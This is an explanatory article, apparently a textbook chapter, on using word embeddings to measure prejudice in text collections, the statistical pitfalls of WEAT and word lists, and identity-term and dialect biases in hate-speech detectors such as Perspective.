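A researcher studying prejudice in a newspaper archive wants to keep the associations that debiasing removes. If the archive's writers link women with nursing, an embedding trained on their articles should show that link. The researcher needs the embedding's scores to describe the archive accurately.

### Which text trained the vectors

An embedding can measure bias in a body of text only if it was trained on that text. When a researcher trains word2vec from scratch, the vectors start as random numbers and take all their associations from the sentences in the training text. A ready-made embedding takes its associations from other text. For example, the gender association of "nurse" in Google's news vectors is evidence only about the news articles that Google used.

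Training from scratch needs a lot of text, and the collections that interest social scientists are often small. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) used several typical ones, including 8,888 New York Times articles (7.2 million words) and 136,000 reviews of history books and biographies (14.3 million words). Google's news vectors come from about 100 billion words. In a small collection, many names and adjectives occur only a few times, so their vectors are unreliable. Antoniak and Mimno still consider word embeddings trained on the collection itself the best choice. A pre-trained model that gives words context-dependent vectors might bring in associations from its original training text, and a small collection doesn't contain enough text to train such a model from scratch.

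Continued training is a compromise in which the researcher takes vectors already trained on a larger text and trains them further on the archive. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, describe this as a way to handle small datasets but warn that it inevitably introduces a bias. The size of that bias differs from word to word, because the extra training can move the vector for a common word in the archive a long way, while the vector for a rare word stays close to its position from the larger text.

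### A century of American stereotypes

The best-known study of this kind compares texts from different decades. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained each one only on books and other texts from its own decade. Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors for words such as "she" and "female" to represent women, did the same for men, and measured how much closer a set of words lay to one average than to the other:

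bias = Σ (‖w − men‖ − ‖w − women‖), summed over the words w

Each term is a difference between two distances, so a positive total means the words are closer to women. For ethnic groups, 20 common surnames per group replace the pronouns and nouns.

They checked the scores against the US census. On average, occupations leaned towards men in the embedding in every decade, but the lean shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those occupations grew. This match alone is weak evidence, because many things changed steadily over those decades. Stronger evidence comes from comparing occupations within each decade, where those with more women tended to lean further towards women in the embedding. A single line fitted across all decades explained 24% of the variation, and adding a separate adjustment for each decade raised this only to 30%. A given score therefore corresponds to roughly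 the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980, which makes it reasonable to compare decades. But the line leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so the score for one occupation in one decade is a poor guide to the share of women in it.

The scores also contained information that employment statistics don't. Garg and colleagues compared crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female a set of present-day occupations were with scores from Google's news vectors. From both measures, they removed the part that the share of women in each occupation could predict. The remainders had a correlation of 0.81, so occupations that people rated as more feminine than their share of women predicted also tended to score as more feminine than predicted in the embedding.

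Old opinion surveys provide a further check. Researchers asked Princeton students in 1933, 1951 and 1969 which traits they associated with various groups. The students' views of Chinese people explained 15% of the variation in the embeddings' scores for the same traits, and changes in students' views between 1933 and 1969 explained 47% of the changes in the scores. The second figure is larger but rests on at most 15 adjectives.

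Garg and colleagues then looked at questions that no survey covers. In 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". The adjectives associated with women changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. In separate embeddings of the New York Times, words for Islam moved closer to words for terrorism after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and again after September 11, 2001. Reports of attacks could produce that shift without any hostile remark about Muslims, so we can't tell from the score how much of the shift was due to prejudice.

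The study has no results for Black Americans. Black and white Americans share so many surnames that the procedure gave almost identical lists for both groups.

### The psychologists' case for the method

Durrheim and colleagues recommend the method to social psychologists. Questionnaires and reaction-time tests measure only living individuals, whereas an embedding measures the language of a whole community, past or present, and can detect associations that writers imply but never state.

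Durrheim and colleagues review evidence of two kinds. The first is about reliability, or whether repeated measurements agree. Researchers test this by retraining an embedding many times on random samples of the same text. In one study, "boyish" was on the masculine side in all 25 versions, and always less masculine than "tough guy". The second is about validity, or whether the scores measure what researchers think they measure. When crowd workers rated 54 words, such as "boxing" and "nanny", their ratings correlated with the words' positions in Google's news vectors at 0.88 for gender, 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class. Durrheim and colleagues conclude that the early literature gives grounds for confidence in the method. *The news in black and white* (2025), which measures racism in South African news, also uses human ratings as one of its checks.

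Retraining the embeddings on samples of a text reveals random error, but an error that affects every sample in the same way will look like a stable result. A measure that rates "boxing" and "nanny" as most people would may still fail to show which of two cities is more prejudiced.

### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether embeddings could be used to compare prejudice between places. They took a random sample of tweets from 2010 to 2014 and matched them to US metropolitan areas using coordinates or the locations in users' profiles. Removing retweets and areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets left 1.12 billion tweets from 214 areas.

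The typical area had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so they trained a baseline word2vec embedding on about 1 million tweets, with the same number from each area. For each area, they then continued training the baseline on 500,000 local tweets. They ran the association test WEAT on each area's embedding, using Caliskan and colleagues' names and their pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score meant that Black names were closer to unpleasant words, compared with white names. They repeated the whole process five times and averaged the scores.

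They compared these scores with five other measures for each area. Two came from volunteers who had taken the Implicit Association Test online. Implicit bias is the volunteers' average test result, and explicit bias is how much warmer they said they felt towards European Americans than African Americans. Two more, racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action, came from surveys of white residents. The last was residential segregation.

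The first row of the table gives the correlation between each measure and the WEAT score. The other rows give the strength of the relationship, on the same scale, after van Loon and colleagues controlled for other characteristics of the areas. The standard controls were poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
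|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Areas whose tweets put Black names closer to unpleasant words also had more implicit bias, and the standard controls hardly changed this. But the relationship almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets, as a share of all the names in the test. With this control, none of the five relationships remained significant.

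The raw correlations were already a reason for caution, because three of the five ran in the wrong direction. Areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores, and so did areas with more opposition to affirmative action or more segregation.

### How a rare name comes to look unpleasant

Van Loon and colleagues explain the result with two known facts. Embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency, regardless of meaning, and people use positive words more often than negative ones. A rare name can therefore end up near unpleasant words just because both are rare.

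For example, suppose each word's vector has two numbers. The first is similar for all the words in the test, and the second is positive for common words and negative for rare ones. Let a typical pleasant word be (0.8, 0.6), a typical unpleasant word (0.8, −0.6), a common name (0.96, 0.28) and a rare name (0.96, −0.28). The common name has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the pleasant word and 0.60 with the unpleasant one. For the rare name, the two figures are reversed. WEAT would report a strong bias in favor of the common name, although neither number measures pleasantness or how people talk about anyone with that name.

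Black names appear more often in tweets from areas where more Black Americans live. The Black share of the population explains over half the variation in the names' relative frequency. The WEAT score was therefore high where few Black Americans lived, and van Loon and colleagues call it "a noisy proxy" for the rarity of Black names.

This also helps explain the correlations' unexpected signs. White residents' racial resentment seems to be higher where more Black people live, so a score that mostly reflects how few Black residents an area has will correlate negatively with it. The two positive correlations may have a similar cause. The online tests averaged the results of all volunteers, including Black volunteers, who probably showed less bias against Black people. Areas with more Black residents would then have lower average bias even if their white residents were no less prejudiced.

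Continued training may make the problem worse. A name that rarely appears in an area's tweets keeps roughly its baseline vector, so the area's score for that name partly reflects how people use it in the rest of the country.

The claim that name frequency explains every one of the correlations is a little too strong. With 214 areas, a result that isn't significant could still reflect a modest real relationship, and the figure for segregation is −0.12 with any of the three sets of controls. The study also doesn't show that the tweets contained no prejudice. But a score that points in the wrong direction for three of the five measures, and adds little once name frequency is known, isn't a usable measure of regional racism.

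Van Loon and colleagues propose either controlling for how often the test words occur or using a training method that removes frequency information from the vectors. The first suits a study that compares many places. Someone with a single archive cannot make that comparison, but could choose Black and white names that occur about equally often in it. Neither remedy corrects distortions that nobody has found yet. Van Loon and colleagues find it worrying that an extensive set of standard controls failed to expose this one.

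They tested only word2vec, so it's unclear how far the problem extends. It could have inflated the earlier results for names in GloVe if African American names are rarer in web text. It could also affect some of Garg and colleagues' results. Asian surnames probably became more common in American writing as the Asian American population grew, and that alone might have moved them away from words such as "barbaric". The gender results are probably less affected, because words like "she" and "he" are common in every decade.

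### Choosing the words

A researcher has to choose words to represent each group and each trait, and the choice can determine the result. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research on bias, which saves effort but doesn't ensure that the words suit a new text.

Some word lists were themselves biased. A list of words for ugliness included "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled". A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test using it would link women to housework in almost any text. One list of unpleasant words included "jail" and "poverty". With that list, a newspaper that campaigned against the imprisonment of poor Black defendants could get a high score for anti-Black bias.

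Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by measuring how close each of six published lists of female words was to a set of unpleasant words in the same embedding. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", and another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". The lists gave similar results in an embedding of romance reviews, but the results varied widely in an embedding of reviews of history books and biographies. A list that works well on one collection may therefore be misleading on another, even when both come from the same website.

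They also proposed a check called coherence. A program ranks the whole vocabulary along the line between two word lists, then takes the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair of lists for career and family scored 0.93, and a pair for women and men scored 0.91. A pair for Black and white names scored only 0.05, because both lists consisted of surnames and both included "Harris" and "Robinson". Any measure of racial bias based on those two lists would be meaningless.

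Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the software from scratch and reproduced most of these results, including the large differences between lists of female words. In Wikipedia articles, a single direction captured the difference between two lists less well when the lists were similar in meaning. The replication found the same pattern in New York Times articles but not in the book reviews, so it was less general than it had seemed.

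Antoniak and Mimno want researchers to document where their word lists come from and test the lists on the text they are studying. Researchers can use coherence to find lists that fail to separate two groups, but not to find prejudiced ones, because the words in a prejudiced list, such as "fat" and "chubby", can still belong together. If two sensible lists produce opposite results, the researcher has to judge which one better represents the idea being measured, because no statistic can determine that.

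### False certainty from short lists

Even a well-chosen list is only a small selection from the words a researcher might have used. WEAT's significance test accounts for this only in part, because it shuffles the names between the two groups but keeps the pleasant and unpleasant words fixed. The p-value therefore doesn't reflect how much the result would change if those words were different.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, also object to the way WEAT averages. WEAT reduces each name's similarities with all the attribute words to averages, then treats those averages as raw data. Suppose individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, about what Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found for neutral words. If the cosines are independent, averages of 16 of them have a standard deviation of only 0.02. A gap of 0.02 between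 two groups is then one standard deviation of the averages, but only a quarter of a standard deviation of the individual cosines. The averages are a reasonable way to compare groups, but a large effect size can give the impression that nearly every word in a list follows the pattern, when many may not.

Their alternative keeps all the individual cosines. For each group word, such as "muslim", a statistical model estimates the average distance to four kinds of words: stereotypes about that group, stereotypes about other groups, neutral words that describe people, and unrelated words. It gives each estimate as a range of plausible values. The last two kinds are controls, which most earlier studies lacked. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether "muslim" is close to "violent" in particular or to words about people in general.

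Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to embeddings of news, web pages and Reddit posts. The ranges were wide. For religion in all three embeddings, and for race in the news and web-page embeddings, stereotypes about a group were not systematically closer to that group's words than stereotypes about other groups. In the Reddit embedding, gender words were much closer to stereotyped occupations than to the control words, but they were about equally close to the occupations stereotyped as male and as female. Individual words sometimes differed from the average. For instance, the attributes nearest to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes about Muslims.

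They conclude that short lists usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias. This conclusion reflects the lists as much as the embeddings. The race lists had only four to six stereotypes per group, and those for Black people were "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless". With so few words, wide ranges are almost inevitable. The method also showed only small differences in the test with flowers and insects, although hardly anyone doubts that association.

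Longer word lists, control words and published score ranges would all make results easier to trust. But a range reflects only the variation among the chosen words. If every Black name in a test is rare, adding more rare names will narrow the range around the same distorted score.

The position of each word is also uncertain. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that the vectors of rarer words are less certain, yet most studies treat every vector as exact. It proposes a way to estimate this uncertainty for GloVe. Such estimates are most needed for the names of minority groups, which are often among the rarest words in a test.

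### Comparing one text with another

Most of these studies test whether one text is more biased than another. This requires a score that depends on the text and not on how the vectors were trained.

Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found that direct bias, the average absolute cosine between neutral words and the gender direction, fails this requirement. They trained several embeddings on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles, changing only the number of dimensions, and the bias score fell as the dimensions increased. They think the cause is geometric, because cosines between unrelated vectors get closer to zero in higher dimensions. For random vectors, the average absolute cosine is about 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 300.

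The score varied more with the training settings than with the choice of text. Changing the length of the vectors could change whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased. The order of occupations, from most male to most female, was fairly stable once vectors had at least 128 numbers, so the method is better at ranking words within one text than at ranking texts. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) notes that embeddings can also change with the training algorithm and the random numbers used to start training.

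Mirzaev and colleagues recommend using identical settings for every text and reporting how much the score varies when the word lists change. They did this for several Reddit forums. The politics forum had a higher average score than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation caused by changing the word lists (p > 0.5). The programming forum was clearly more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001). Identical settings make a comparison fair, but they don't show which settings rank the texts correctly when different settings produce different rankings.

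Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, argue that a good bias score should have the same possible range in every embedding and should be zero only when no word in the test leans towards either group. They prove that neither WEAT's score for a single word nor its effect size meets both requirements.

WEAT's scores for a single word aren't reliably comparable across embeddings, because the largest possible score varies. That maximum is the distance between the averages of the two attribute sets, after rescaling each attribute vector to length 1. For example, if one set contains only "he" and the other only "she", an embedding with he = (1, 0) and she = (0, 1) allows scores up to about 1.41. In an embedding with he = (0.8, 0.6) and she = (0.6, 0.8), the maximum is about 0.28. A score of 0.25 is therefore small in the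 first embedding but close to the maximum in the second.

The effect size, d, always lies between −2 and 2, but it fails the second requirement because it can be zero even when every word scores towards one gender or the other. Suppose "physics" scores 0.3 towards men and "biology" 0.3 towards women, while "sculpture" scores 0.3 towards men and "dance" 0.3 towards women. The science words and the arts words both average zero, so d is zero. If every word scored equally far towards men, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be undefined.

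A larger d doesn't always mean a clearer stereotype either. Schröder and colleagues measured the gender lean of job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When they used fewer titles, the stereotypically male and female jobs separated more cleanly, but d was lower. They advise researchers to use WEAT, always with its p-value, to confirm that an association exists, but not to measure its strength. A historian could use it to show that a newspaper linked men with science in both 1950 and 1980, but not that the link had weakened by a third.

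Direct bias fails the second requirement too, and a few unusual word pairs can distort it. A gender direction computed from 25 gendered word pairs in BERT mostly reflected two pairs that differed a lot from the rest. Without those two, the direction fitted the other 23 better. Comparing each pair with the final direction is an easy way to catch this. Schröder and colleagues leave open whether a better formula would solve the remaining problems or whether cosines are simply a limited guide to social bias.

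The comparison with census data partly addresses these objections for gender. Garg and colleagues' measure also has no fixed range, but they showed that its relationship with the share of women in an occupation hardly changed over the century. Researchers comparing newspapers or cities usually have no such outside measure to calibrate against.

### Black and white as opposite poles

Many measures of racial bias place words on a line between two poles, one for each group. The researcher averages the vectors for words or names that represent each group, subtracts one average from the other, and measures where other words fall along the resulting direction. A word's score depends only on the difference between its similarities to the two poles. A word with a similarity of 0.30 to the Black pole and 0.20 to the white pole scores 0.10 towards Black. A word with similarities of 0.10 and 0 gets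 the same score, although it has little to do with either group.

*Whose Centre Holds?* (*Social Science Computer Review*, June 2026) questions the assumption that the two poles are symmetrical and equally informative. It draws on research about normativity, which means treating one group as the unstated standard. American writers often mention that a person is Black but leave whiteness unstated, and as a result many sentences about white people contribute nothing to the white pole. The word "white" also occurs in sentences about paint, wine and snow. This fits Dutta's search experiment, in which "White" was the only racial label that made no significant difference to a police report's scores.

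If the white pole is poorly defined, a change in a word's score may have nothing to do with how writers describe white people. Reporting the word's similarity to each pole separately would at least show which similarity had changed, but it wouldn't recover the associations that writers left unstated because they took whiteness for granted.

Names are one way to represent white people without using the word "white". *Anchoring race* compares ways of building the poles in embeddings of American news, South African news and Wikipedia. Poles built from sub-Saharan African and European names were more stable than those built from other categories, carried over better between embeddings and agreed most closely with human ratings. Poles built from American names carried over less well.

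In a study of American text, a line between a Nigerian name and a German one may partly measure how foreign a word seems, because the names differ in nationality and often in religion as well as race. Most Black Americans don't have Nigerian names, and writers may describe Nigerians quite differently from Black Americans. Sub-Saharan African names are also likely to be rare in American newspapers, which could cause the same problem that van Loon and colleagues found in tweets.

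## Detecting prejudiced or hateful text with embedding-based classifiers

A word embedding trained on a newspaper archive reflects the archive as a whole, so it can't show which articles were prejudiced. Researchers and website moderators find individual prejudiced texts with a detector, which is a classifier that scores one text at a time.

### From a comment to a flag

A simple detector scores a comment's embedding with a weighted sum, as described earlier, and flags the comment if the score is above a threshold.

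Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first is high for insulting wording, and the second is high for subjects that often come up in abusive writing. Hateful comments in the training data tended to be high on both, so the classifier gives both numbers positive weights, say 2 and 1. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, subtracts 1, and flags the comment if the total is above zero.

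The comment "I had lunch with my gay neighbour" might have the embedding (0.1, 0.9). Its total is 2 × 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1, so the detector flags it, which is a false positive. With "tall" instead of "gay", the embedding might be (0.1, 0.1) and the total −0.7, so the comment would pass.

A biased embedding can also cause a false negative. "Women are too emotional to run a company" is politely worded, and ordinary writing often links women with emotion, so an encoder might place the sentence near harmless remarks, at (0.3, 0.2). The total is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so the detector doesn't flag it.

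Researchers have documented the first error repeatedly since 2017, whereas the second is mostly an inference. Detectors miss more hate against some groups than against others, but there is little direct evidence that an encoder's stereotypes cause this.

### How unequal errors distort a count

In another invented example, a researcher collects 1,000 comments about each of two groups, and 5% of the comments about each group are prejudiced. The detector catches 80% of the prejudiced comments about each group. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless comments about the first group and 10% of those about the second.

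| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced comments | 50 | 50 |
| Prejudiced comments flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless comments | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 19 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 59 | 135 |

Based on the totals, the researcher would report more than twice as much prejudice against the second group, although both groups face the same amount. About 68% of the flags for the first group are correct, but only 30% of those for the second are.

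False positives matter this much because harmless comments outnumber prejudiced ones by 19 to 1. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless comments about both groups but caught only 40% of the prejudiced comments against the second, it would flag 39 comments about that group in total. Halving the catch rate removes 20 flags, whereas the higher false positive rate added 76.

Missed prejudiced comments and false flags can also offset each other in the total. A detector that caught 42% of the prejudiced comments about the second group and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones would flag 21 prejudiced and 38 harmless comments. That makes 59, the same total as for the first group. A detector can therefore flag equal numbers of comments about two groups without treating them alike.

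### Identity terms

The best-documented detector is Perspective, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017 and will shut down on December 31, 2026. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, so a politely worded stereotype may not count. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool.

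Jigsaw researchers were among the first to describe the problem with identity terms. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of a toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

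In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, more than half of its comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model could therefore label the training comments more accurately by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity, even if every label was correct.

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages that contained the most affected words. They assumed these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short.

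They tested the resulting classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ...". The AUC, the chance that a toxic sentence scores higher than a harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead lowered it to 0.946. On ordinary comments, the targeted passages made almost no difference.

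The harm from a false positive depends on what a website does with the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes high-scoring comments, its users will find it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

An overall accuracy figure can't show whether a detector wrongly flags harmless comments about a group or misses abuse against it. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) use two measures to separate these errors. The first pairs harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that don't, and calculates the share of pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher. For example, if two harmless comments score 0.4 and 0.7 and two toxic comments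 score 0.6 and 0.9, the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, giving 0.75. A low result suggests false positives. The second measure pairs toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that don't, and a low result suggests that the detector misses abuse.

Identity terms can influence a detector even after training meant to prevent it. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied a RoBERTa-based detector whose training had reduced its bias against harmless sentences containing identity terms. They averaged the vectors of short sentences such as "They are terrible" to find a direction for negative sentiment. They then calculated whether moving the vectors of 1,000 random tweets slightly in that direction would raise their toxicity scores.

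The move raised the score for 87% of the tweets on average when the words were very negative, and for none when they were neutral or positive. The detector had learned to distinguish praise from insults, but when the sentences named a group instead of using "they", neutral and sometimes positive sentences also raised the scores for certain groups and types of toxicity.

### Dialect and slang

By 2019, there was also evidence of bias against African-American English, including in the labels that detectors learn from. In a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in the dialect correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In another, of about 100,000 tweets, it correlated at 0.36 with the label "abusive". Detectors trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African-American English.

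Part of the correlation may come from how researchers chose the tweets. They built the smaller collection by searching for about 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets in African-American English may have been unusually likely to contain slurs. But the labellers' judgement also mattered. Crowd workers were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African-American English offensive when the instructions pointed out its dialect and the author's likely race.

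Perspective showed a similar pattern. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that it scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. Some of the flagged tweets may have been toxic, so these are not false positive rates.

*SLAyiNG* (2025) provides a more direct test by running two detectors on examples of queer slang that people had confirmed were harmless. A fastText classifier used to filter Dolma, a collection of training text for language models, flagged 7.81% of them. HateBERT, a detector based on BERT, flagged 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, got the highest scores. But the detectors also flagged drag slang such as "throw shade", which has roots in African-American and Latin American communities.

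Context-dependent embeddings evidently don't solve the problem on their own, since the BERT-based detector made about four times as many errors. But the two detectors were trained on different labels, so the difference may not come from their embeddings. The rates also don't show how much of the over-flagging is specific to queer slang, because detectors may wrongly flag other informal language too.

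Reclaimed slurs can make a detector look more biased against a group than it is. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four chat models prompted to act as hate-speech detectors. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When Wang and Song used the same sentences for every group, the model's false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the others. The flags on reclaimed slurs would still silence people who use those words harmlessly, but they don't show that the model reacts to every mention of Black people.

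### Hate that detectors miss

Wang and Song also provide recent evidence that models miss hateful sentences about some groups more often than others. They used 325 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of tests for hate-speech detectors. Each template had a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, they calculated the share of hateful sentences that a model missed, minus the average share it missed for the other six groups.

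Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hate against women more often by 8.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4 points. These gaps don't show up in overall accuracy, which was at least 95% for all four models on the full set of HateCheck sentences, with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally.

The models also explained their decisions. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but the consistency of the contrast suggests that the models treat hostility to women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex lowered Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, and the change was not statistically significant.

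This is indirect evidence about embedding-based detectors, because the models answered a written prompt instead of passing a vector to a classifier. Wang and Song cite earlier work on systems closer to these detectors. HateCheck, published in 2021, reported that fine-tuned BERT classifiers made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

Neither result shows that detectors miss prejudice because it matches a stereotype. Most of the missed sentences that Wang and Song describe express open dislike or disgust, which no common stereotype makes sound normal. This explanation is more plausible for polite remarks such as "You are so smart for a woman", which Nejadgholi and colleagues give as an example of an insult containing a positive word. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that readers need background knowledge to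 recognise. But its scores also depend on rudeness and are calculated without the surrounding conversation, so it could miss such remarks even if its embeddings contained no stereotypes.

### Labels, samples and embeddings

A false positive can come from the choice of training comments, the people who labelled them or the embedding. The Wikipedia classifier illustrates the first cause, since adding harmless examples reduced its bias with no change to the network's design. The tweets in African-American English illustrate the second. As in the hiring and admissions experiments, a model that learns from biased labels reproduces their bias.

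An embedding can also link a group with abuse before a developer labels any data. In *Thesis Distillation*, a summary of a doctoral thesis on hate-speech detection, Elsafoury (2023) measured how close words such as "woman", "lesbian" and "Mexican" are to swear words in 15 static embeddings. The association was significantly stronger for marginalised groups than for others. A debiased version of word2vec scored lower on this measure than the original for women (0.205 vs 0.293), but about the same for gay, bisexual and transgender people (0.446 vs 0.475) and for non-white people (0.471 vs 0.456).

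Elsafoury also compared these causes in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa detectors that she fine-tuned on comments labelled by Jigsaw. Bias in the labelled data affected fairness more than bias in the pre-trained models. The most effective remedy was to add copies of the comments with the groups swapped, so that each group appeared in similar contexts. On one measure, this reduced the sensitivity of BERT's scores to the racial group mentioned in a comment from 0.030 to 0.003.

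Balancing the share of toxic comments across groups without swapping groups in the texts worsened the equivalent score for gender in all three models. Elsafoury warns that the test texts also contained swapped groups, which may have favoured detectors trained on swapped texts.

The labelled data therefore seems to matter more, at least in fine-tuned detectors, though the embedding can preserve a bias that the labels no longer contain. Steed and colleagues' experiments pointed to both conclusions. Outside researchers can measure Perspective's bias against African-American English but can't separate its causes because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw did not document who labelled the comments.

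### Embeddings from abusive websites

An embedding that has absorbed a lot of prejudice may be better at recognising it. Elsafoury compared five static embeddings. Word2vec and a version of GloVe were trained on news and Wikipedia, and the other three on Twitter, the slang website Urban Dictionary, and 4chan and 8chan, two forums known for racist and sexist posts. She used each embedding as the frozen input to the same type of neural network, then trained the network on five collections of hateful or abusive text. The embeddings from social media and forums were better than those from news and Wikipedia at detecting abuse and at sorting offensive words into categories.

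A likely reason is that an embedding can place a word near other insults only if its training text used the word that way. An embedding trained only on encyclopedia articles would therefore miss many slurs and innocent-looking phrases that racists use as code. If debiasing removed the associations between such words and insults, the detector might lose useful information.

However, the result doesn't show that prejudice itself improves detection. Posts on 4chan differ from Wikipedia articles in spelling, grammar and slang as well as in prejudice, and they resemble the posts that a hate-speech detector has to classify. If stereotypes were responsible, the more biased embeddings should have performed better, but Elsafoury found no consistent correlation between performance and four measures of social bias, including WEAT and RNSB. She considers the question unresolved because the bias measures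 are unreliable.

A detector can also perform better overall while producing more false positives for some groups. Elsafoury measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall across all texts. A detector could raise its F1 by catching many more slurs, even if it also flagged more harmless comments by gay users. Elsafoury similarly suspects that a detector that performs well may have learned to associate hateful content with marginalised groups.

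### Detectors as graders of other models

Researchers also use detectors to evaluate language models. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about professions, religions and other groups, and had several language models complete them. A BERT classifier trained on toxic online comments then labelled 0.30% of the texts about African Americans as toxic, compared with 0.19% of those about European Americans.

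That gap is about one text in 1,000, so a false positive rate 0.1 percentage points higher for texts about African Americans would produce it. Dhamala and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing people's names with "Person" before scoring, although other words could still hint at race. They also compared the classifier with crowd workers' judgements, but on only 152 texts, all from the part of the test about gender, so the comparison can't show whether the classifier was equally accurate for each racial group. A sentiment tool that uses a word list instead of embeddings also rated a larger share of texts about African Americans as negative (8.2%) than texts about European Americans (7.5%), which gives the result some independent support.

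To measure whether texts about professions leaned male or female, Dhamala and colleagues used word vectors from a hard-debiased version of word2vec, so that a word such as "nurse" would not count as female. One of their scores used the most gendered word in each text. They also counted words such as "he" and "she". The methods usually agreed, but in BERT's texts about arts and entertainment, the word counts labeled 104 texts male and 68 female, while the embedding labeled 133 male and 153 female.

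Perspective's errors became more visible as language models improved. Welbl and colleagues trained one language model on web pages and others on the same data after removing pages that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. They then used Perspective to score what each model wrote. Among texts that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of those from the original model contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter.

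One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. The exact percentages mean little with one reader and 50 texts, but a larger study with 49 human raters showed the same general pattern. After strong filtering, most texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. Highly scored texts from one heavily filtered model included descriptions of a beer (0.90) and truffle oil (0.87). As a model produces toxic text less often, the detector's mistakes make up a larger share of what it flags, as in the invented example when prejudice is rare.

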